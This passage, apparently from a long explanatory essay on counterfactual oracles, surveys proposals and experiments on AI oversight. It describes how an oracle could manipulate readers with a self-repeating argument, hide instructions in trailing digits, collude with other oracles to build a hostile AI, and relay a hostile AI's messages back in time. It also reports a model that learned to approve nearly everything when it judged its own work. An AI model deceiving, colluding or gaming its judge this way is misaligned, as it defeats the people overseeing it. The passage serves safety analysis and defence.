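M′ is a copy of the oracle, n is the number of questions in the tree whose answers are hidden, and the sum covers all of those questions except Q. Suppose there are three such questions, with distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their losses are −0.45, 0 and 0.45, which add up to zero. If the copies make people more predictable and every distance falls by 0.1, the copies gain nothing, because the three losses stay the same.

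evhub wasn't sure that this would work, because the formula leaves out every question whose answer people read. That is a serious gap. A copy can influence the engineer only if the engineer reads its answer, and its own question then has no place in the formula, so it loses nothing by helping the others. The formula also fails when the main answer is the only hidden one, because n − 1 is then zero. For the bridge, this happens in 97% of the cases where the main answer is hidden.

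He also noticed that the subtracted term doesn't affect gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The term doesn't depend on M(Q), so it shifts the loss by the same amount whatever the oracle answers and leaves the steps unchanged. According to evhub, this shows that gradient descent doesn't distinguish between a model that pursues reward in one episode and one that pursues it across several. He concluded that none of his proposals would work unless developers could directly produce a model that pursues the loss they specify.

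Wei Dai thought this deserved its own post. In iterated amplification, as he understood it, the people training the model would also look inside it and penalise goals they didn't intend. He didn't see how this could work at the lower levels, where the person and the model together are not yet very capable.

### An argument that persuades its readers to repeat it

Another commenter in *Contest* raised an objection that applies even if the oracle only tries to minimise the distance. The oracle could answer every question with the same text, an argument that persuades its readers to give that text as their own answer. In the bridge example, the town asks its question and an erasure hides the answer. The engineer then asks the oracle about repair costs, reads the argument and copies it out. The copy matches the oracle's stored answer exactly, so the distance is zero.

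Christiano's reply to Wei Dai doesn't rule this out. Each copy of the oracle can care only about its own question and still do best by giving the argument, if it expects the other copies to give it too. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, which erasures are meant to prevent. An honest answer would usually score slightly worse, because the engineer would word it differently.

The argument fails on questions that people answer without help. Developers could limit the depth of the tree and label each question with its level. At the lowest level people work alone, so the oracle maximizes its reward by predicting their honest answer. One level up, people read those honest answers, and so on up to the main question. evhub's formula sets no such limit. Even with a limit, this works only if the oracle does not try to increase its rewards at other levels and people keep to the limit.

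### Having people think for longer instead

Wei Dai asked what the subquestions added. People could instead ask the oracle to predict what someone would write after thinking normally for a while, as in his own entry about forum posts.

If people have to answer every subquestion themselves, it is better to have a few of them work on the whole question together. At an hour each, 121 answers take about as much work as three people do in a week. Three people working together can share what they learn, while someone answering an isolated subquestion may never hear about a fact that changes the whole problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

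The subquestions save work only if people can read the oracle's answers to them. The engineer then spends about one hour on a question that would otherwise take 121. But Wei Dai feared that the oracle would manipulate these same answers.

The choice therefore depends on how hard the question is. If a team could answer it in a few months, the town can promise to pay for that work after an erasure and avoid nested questions. Amplification might be worth the extra risk for questions that no affordable team could answer.

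### Whether splitting helps a weaker judge

Amplification also assumes that people who can't judge a whole answer can judge its parts. Experiments have begun to test this, but none uses erasures or tests evhub's entry directly.

An early experiment measured how much an unreliable assistant helps people who are given no set method for splitting up a question. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave two groups of five people 100 hard multiple-choice questions each and let them chat with a language model. They excluded from the results one person in each group who did better alone than the model. With its help, the others scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided.

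*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting more directly. It used instructions that a simple program can check a response against, such as a word limit or a required keyword. AI judges either gave one verdict on a whole response or checked each requirement separately.

| Judge | Accepts a correct response | Accepts a requirement that was met | Rejects a faulty response | Rejects a requirement that was not met |
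|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.7% | 87.3% | 66.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 86.0% | 70.9% | 71.2% |

The smaller judge gained more from splitting. But these figures overstate the benefit, because a response is correct only if it meets every requirement. If the judge's errors are independent, the smaller judge would accept all three requirements of a correct response 67% of the time, which is still well above 47.7%. With five requirements, the rate falls to 51% for the smaller judge and 47% for the larger judge, which is worse than the larger judge does with a single verdict.

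The judges in the table worked from the true list of requirements. Dash and colleagues also trained a small model on the judges' verdicts and varied the source of the list. Before training, the model scored 73.9% on a test of following instructions. Training with the smaller judge raised this to 75.1% with lists from the untrained model, 82.4% with lists from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, and 85.9% with the true requirements. With DeepSeek's lists, switching to the larger judge added only 1.6 points. Amplification may likewise depend a lot on how well people choose their subquestions.

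Another test bears on Wei Dai's worry that a model could influence the standard used to score it. When the small model judged its own responses and training updated it as both responder and judge, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. It had learned to approve almost everything, because training rewarded lenient verdicts as much as better responses. When a fixed copy of the starting model acted as judge, the score stayed at 73.8% after 200 steps. This fits Christiano's point that it matters whether training gives a model credit for changing the standard. Several safeguards, including examples with known verdicts, prevented the collapse and raised the score to 77.0% after 100 steps.

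Two other studies found that AI judges are good at checking parts. *VERDI* (2026) split GPT-4.1-mini's checks of 476 human-labeled samples into parts. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 10 points on four criteria but fell on two others, from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. The study attributes these drops to outdated labels, and a later review confirmed 67 such cases. In *FineVerify* (2026), AI models split compound questions into requirements and checked candidate answers against web pages. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of GPT-5-mini's 118 verdicts. These questions were easy to split because each already listed the conditions its answer had to meet.

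The results for human judges are less encouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied people checking the work of AI agents and built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. An engineer who reads three clear subanswers could likewise become more confident without being right more often.

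Splitting may be more helpful for finding out what people want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had an AI model turn the design of a website into a tree of small choices, so that users could pick or rank options without expertise. On 37 test cases with simulated users and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of the user's requirements in the final plan was 0.554, compared with 0.359 after an ordinary conversation and 0.464 with no conversation at all. That is a 54% improvement over an ordinary conversation and a 19% improvement over no conversation. The improvement over no conversation was 39% for GPT-5 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only one real user tried the method, on ten cases.

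### When the person believes what they read

Whether help improves a judgment also depends on how the judge uses it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a weaker AI judge a critic instead of splitting the question. A stronger model solved a coding problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution, and the critic said whether it agreed. They measured the judge's accuracy with a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

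The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no significant effect in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges checked much less themselves once they could read the critic's assessment, and merely summarised it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. But these judges passed on what they had read without testing it, which is a mild version of what the self-repeating argument requires.

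A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. The gains are also new for this kind of task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reported that debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly, unless the debaters could see information the judge could not.

### Questions that get harder when someone splits them

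Splitting a question into parts can itself be used to deceive. In an *obfuscated argument*, someone divides a claim into many parts, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. A judge with time to check only one of 100 parts has a 1% chance of finding the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) warns that a dishonest AI can turn an easy question into intractable parts in this way. As a remedy, it proposes that one AI split the claim and another give each part a probability. The first AI must then pick one of these probabilities and claim that it is too high or too low.

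evhub's entry offers some protection, because the engineer chooses the subquestions and has no reason to hide an error among them. That protection would weaken if the engineer asked the oracle which subquestions to ask. Christiano and colleagues expect that people might eventually delegate this task to a very capable model.

Even when a question is split honestly, it can leave subquestions that people can't judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an AI is secretly working against its developers. One subquestion is how relevant an experiment on another model is, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the main question. The uncertainties may also be linked. Three experiments may all rely on the same doubtful assumption, and a person who sees only the three subanswers may not notice.

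## Keeping other parties from writing the answer

When people ask an oracle for work they would have produced, someone else may produce it instead. The user cousin_it found this problem in an entry they submitted to *Contest*. The entry asks people to promise that, if an erasure hides the oracle's answer, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message, so in a read episode people get next week's advice today. It might include disaster locations, scientific papers or anything else that fits the size limit.

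Suppose a hostile AI takes over during the week after an erasure. On the last day it controls the computers, so it can write the message itself. An oracle that foresees this does best by predicting the hostile AI's message, and people then read that message in episodes where no takeover has happened yet. The oracle is only predicting accurately, since an erasure removes its incentive to manipulate people, but the erasure doesn't change the incentives of whoever writes the ground truth. Moving from a public forum to a private one keeps out strangers, but not an AI that controls the forum's computers or its members.

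This can be dangerous even if the oracle is less capable than the hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same problem in language models and argue that even a rough guess at what such an AI would write could do serious harm.

### How a message travels further back

One oracle can bring a message back only as far as its own horizon. But cousin_it noticed that oracles with overlapping horizons can relay one, the prize-winning flaw known as the *bucket chain*. Suppose people ask two oracles for messages from the future, and a hostile AI will take over on the evening of day 2 if nothing changes:

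1. On the morning of day 0, people ask oracle A what they will write on the morning of day 2.
2. On the morning of day 1, they ask oracle B what they will write on the morning of day 3.

If an erasure hides B's answer, the hostile AI is in control by day 3 and writes the message. B therefore does best to predict a harmful message. At an erasure rate of 1%, people have a 99% chance of reading that prediction on day 1. Suppose it persuades them to run a program that turns out to be another hostile AI, which takes over that evening.

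A's horizon ends before the original takeover, so A would have been safe on its own. But if A's answer is erased, people still ask B on day 1, probably read the harmful message and lose control that evening. The new AI then writes the message on day 2, so A's best prediction is also a harmful message. People read it on day 0, more than two days before the original takeover. If they ask such a question every day, the message can keep moving earlier. cousin_it thought it could come from decades in the future.

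Armstrong analysed a version in which people ask only for a number. The hostile AI offers to reward the oracle if its answer leads people to run a hostile AI earlier. The AI would either make the predicted number come true or break into the oracle's system and give it the maximum reward. The oracle could hide its instructions in the last digits of the number, where they would hardly affect its accuracy. Ten extra decimal places, for example, add room for about 33 bits, so people should ask for no more digits than they need.

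Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. In Wei Dai's "Consequentialist" entry, the oracle picks the action with the best consequences. If one action would stop a hostile AI and another would let it win, cousin_it expected the oracle to recommend the second, because the winning AI could give the oracle full reward.

### What the chain depends on

The chain works only if a hostile AI would arise in the erased world, within the horizon of at least one oracle, and would want to send a message. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI might not want to, because it would have to give something up in its own world for a gain in a world where no erasure happened.

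This resembles *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment in decision theory. Someone tosses a coin, gets tails and asks you for $100. They explain that they would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if they had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying looks like a good policy before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, it seems only to lose you $100.

Suppose the hostile AI loses one unit of whatever it values by writing the message, and gains one unit from an earlier takeover. Before the draw, a policy of writing the message is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98 units. After an erasure, the AI can only lose the one unit, so it will write the message only if it judges its choices by what would have been best before the draw. The oracle doesn't need to reason in this unusual way. But the actual loss from writing a message is very small, so even a slight willingness to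 accept it might be enough.

cousin_it concluded that people should not use counterfactual oracles that can give long answers, and submitted this conclusion as an entry. The danger would be greatest if a project to build safe AI relied on an oracle. After an erasure the project would lose the oracle's help, which would make a hostile AI more likely in exactly the world that the oracle predicts. Wei Dai called the conclusion "too categorical", because using such an oracle might still be the best option if the probabilities were right. He agreed that the problem was very general and might affect Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop and iterated amplification too.

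### Shorter horizons

Armstrong suggested asking only about the next few minutes. A hostile AI would then have only those few minutes to take over and reward the oracle, but almost none of the questions people wanted to ask have answers that soon. A more flexible rule allows longer answers only for shorter horizons. People might accept a page of text about the next hour, but only a "yes" or "no" about the next year. This rule would still exclude Wei Dai's winning entry on forum posts, which needs both long answers and a horizon of weeks or months.

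Gurkenglas estimated that reading one message drawn at random from those people might write carries a risk equal to the usual risk of disaster over the period the message covers. Suppose a hostile AI has a 0.1% chance of taking over in any month, and would always send a harmful message. Reading a message from a month ahead then carries a 0.1% risk. Reading four rounds of forum posts, each covering three months, carries a total risk of about 1.2%, even if people read them all in one week. People also face that year's ordinary risk as they live through it.

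The risk can be higher if the oracle gets a point only for an exact match. Suppose people would write any of 10,000 messages with equal probability, while the hostile AI would always write the same one. If the chance of a takeover is 0.1%, each human message has a probability of about 0.01%, so the hostile message is the most likely one and the oracle's best answer. Partial credit for similar messages makes the oracle less likely to choose the hostile message, because a typical human message resembles many of the others.

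A short horizon can also backfire if people ask for something unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model that has to assume a full solution to AI alignment appears very soon may conclude that an AI produced it. Suppose people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a solution this month, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI takes over and publishes a fake one. If the scorer counts only the months in which somebody publishes a solution, ten out of eleven solutions are fakes. If people instead ask for the progress report they will write at the end of the month, whatever it contains, the hostile AI writes only one report in 1,000.

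Hubinger and colleagues also consider splitting research into many short questions and asking them in parallel. This keeps each question's time horizon short, but every question adds some risk. If each of 1,000 answers has an independent 0.1% chance of coming from a hostile AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The total risk is much lower if all the answers depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether hostile AI is feasible yet, because the answers are then probably all safe or all harmful. Hubinger and colleagues advise against feeding one answer into the next question, because a year of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI.

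### A date that no horizon crosses

The chain breaks if everyone agrees on a date that no oracle's horizon may cross. In the example, that date could be the morning of day 2. People can still ask A on day 0, because its horizon ends that morning, but they have to wait until day 2 to ask B. A harmful message from day 3 can then reach day 2 but not day 0. Armstrong notes that this protects every earlier oracle as long as no hostile AI arises by other means before the date.

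As the date approaches, people can only ask about shorter periods. If the date is 1 July, they can ask about the next three months on 1 April but only about the next day on 30 June. Nobody can ask a one-year question unless the dates are at least a year apart. A single owner who ignores the date can also reconnect the chain for everyone else.

### A pause after every erasure

cousin_it later found a rule that costs less. Whenever an erasure hides an answer with a horizon of N days, people stop using oracles for N days. This goes further than the rule against asking the same question again, because it covers every question. In the example, an erasure of A's answer on day 0 means that nobody asks B on day 1. No harmful message arrives from B, people write the message on day 2 themselves, and A does best to predict what they write.

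As long as there are no erasures, people can ask as often as they like. Erasures leave them without an oracle for longer when the horizon is longer. With one question a day and an erasure rate of 1%, people spend about 6% of days without an oracle if the horizon is a week, 22% if it is 30 days and 78% if it is a year.

Another participant suggested buying "erasure insurance", which pays out only after an erasure. At an erasure rate of 1%, insurance that pays $1 million would cost about $10,000 plus the insurer's margin. cousin_it thought an oracle's owner could use the payout to compensate clients during the pause.

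The pause stops messages from passing between oracles, but a message can still make a single jump. B's horizon still includes the takeover on day 2, so its answer on day 1 is still harmful. The money could also help here if people spent it on preventing a takeover in the erased world.

The rule protects people now only if they will also keep to it later. A's answer on day 0 is safe only if people would stop asking on day 1, when they might badly want an answer. cousin_it made this point about an earlier version of the precaution, which allowed only short horizons that never overlapped. That version would have needed worldwide coordination, and people would always have been tempted to make exceptions.

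### Hiding every oracle's answer at once

Armstrong also proposed rewarding an oracle only if erasures hide its own answer and those of all other oracles during its horizon. A would then predict a world in which nobody reads B's answer either. If each oracle has a separate 1% chance of erasure, both answers are hidden only once in 10,000 times. A single draw for all the oracles restores the 1% chance, but every owner loses their answers at the same time.

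A commenter on *Oracle paper* had suggested something similar, an oracle that assumes people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. People could then ask again after an erasure. But the answer would describe a world where nobody uses the oracle for the whole horizon, which is less like the reader's world than a world missing only one answer.

A shared draw also guards against two oracles creating a hostile AI. Armstrong at first thought that the chain could only hasten one that was coming anyway. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, he argues that two counterfactual oracles with separate draws could create one, by each hiding in its answer the design of an AI that would give the other maximum reward. When oracle A's answer is erased, people probably still read oracle B's, and the AI they build from it rewards A.

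Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on average, the new AI would give a score of 1, and a dishonest answer scores 0 if both answers are hidden. When an oracle's own answer is erased, its expected score is 0.8 for honesty and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 for the deal. With a shared draw, the deal's expected score is 0, because B's answer is hidden whenever A's counts. The deal also fails if people could not build the AI before the horizon ends, which is another reason to keep horizons short. Armstrong does not claim that oracles would automatically make such deals, since that depends on how they reason and what precautions people take.

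The difficulty is knowing which oracles to include. Someone may be running one in secret, and a commenter pointed out that an oracle might make the deal merely because it suspects others exist. Hubinger and colleagues similarly think that asking a language model to assume people ignore its own output is probably not enough, and that it should predict a world with no powerful AI systems.

### Rewarding early accuracy

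Armstrong also suggested guarding an oracle with a shutdown system and asking it for a series of predictions instead of one. The oracle might predict a share price for every week of the next year, with the early weeks counting far more than the later ones. People shut the oracle down if a takeover seems imminent, and it loses all its reward if this happens before the year ends.

If each week counts half as much as the one before, the first four weeks provide about 94% of the possible reward. A hostile AI that takes over after week 25 can influence only about one part in 34 million of the reward. For an oracle that has predicted well until then, even a tiny chance of a shutdown would far outweigh anything it could gain from a deal with that AI. But the later predictions hardly affect the reward, so an oracle in training would have little reason to get them right. The design also doesn't protect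 against an oracle honestly predicting a text that a hostile AI will write.

### Reading only a noisy summary

Gurkenglas proposed letting the oracle predict messages from the future but never showing people a whole message. The oracle gives the probability of each possible message, and a program draws 100 messages from that distribution. Hostile AIs might have written some of them, say ten, so the program only answers a question about the whole collection, such as how many messages sound panicked to a simple text scanner, and adds random noise to the result.

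The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Gurkenglas set the noise so that changing one message shifts the probability of any given result by at most about 1%. Ten hostile messages can therefore change that probability by a factor between about 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105, so the hostile AIs can barely affect what people read, whatever they write.

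So much noise also hides the honest messages. The noise meets the 1% limit by dividing the probability of a result by 1.01 for each step away from the true count, which gives an average error of about 100. The true count can only be between 0 and 100, so the published figure would reveal almost nothing about it.

Gurkenglas also mentioned a looser limit, under which the ten hostile messages together can at most double or halve the probability of a result. That gives them about one bit of influence and reduces the average error to about 14 messages. People could then tell a week in which 80 messages sound panicked from one in which 10 do. Drawing more messages would not reduce the error as a share of the sample, because the number of hostile messages would grow in proportion.

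Wei Dai replied that the method seemed to rule out many desirable uses of a counterfactual oracle, including all his own entries, and that counting panicked messages did not seem very useful. A forum post or a research report is valuable for its details, which the noise destroys. Gurkenglas suggested asking for stock prices instead and having a program look for a trading strategy that would stay profitable even if some of the forecasts were fake. The program would need an estimate of how many were fake. Traders who assumed fewer could use bolder strategies, and Gurkenglas noted that those willing to assume the lowest risk of a hostile AI would outcompete the others.
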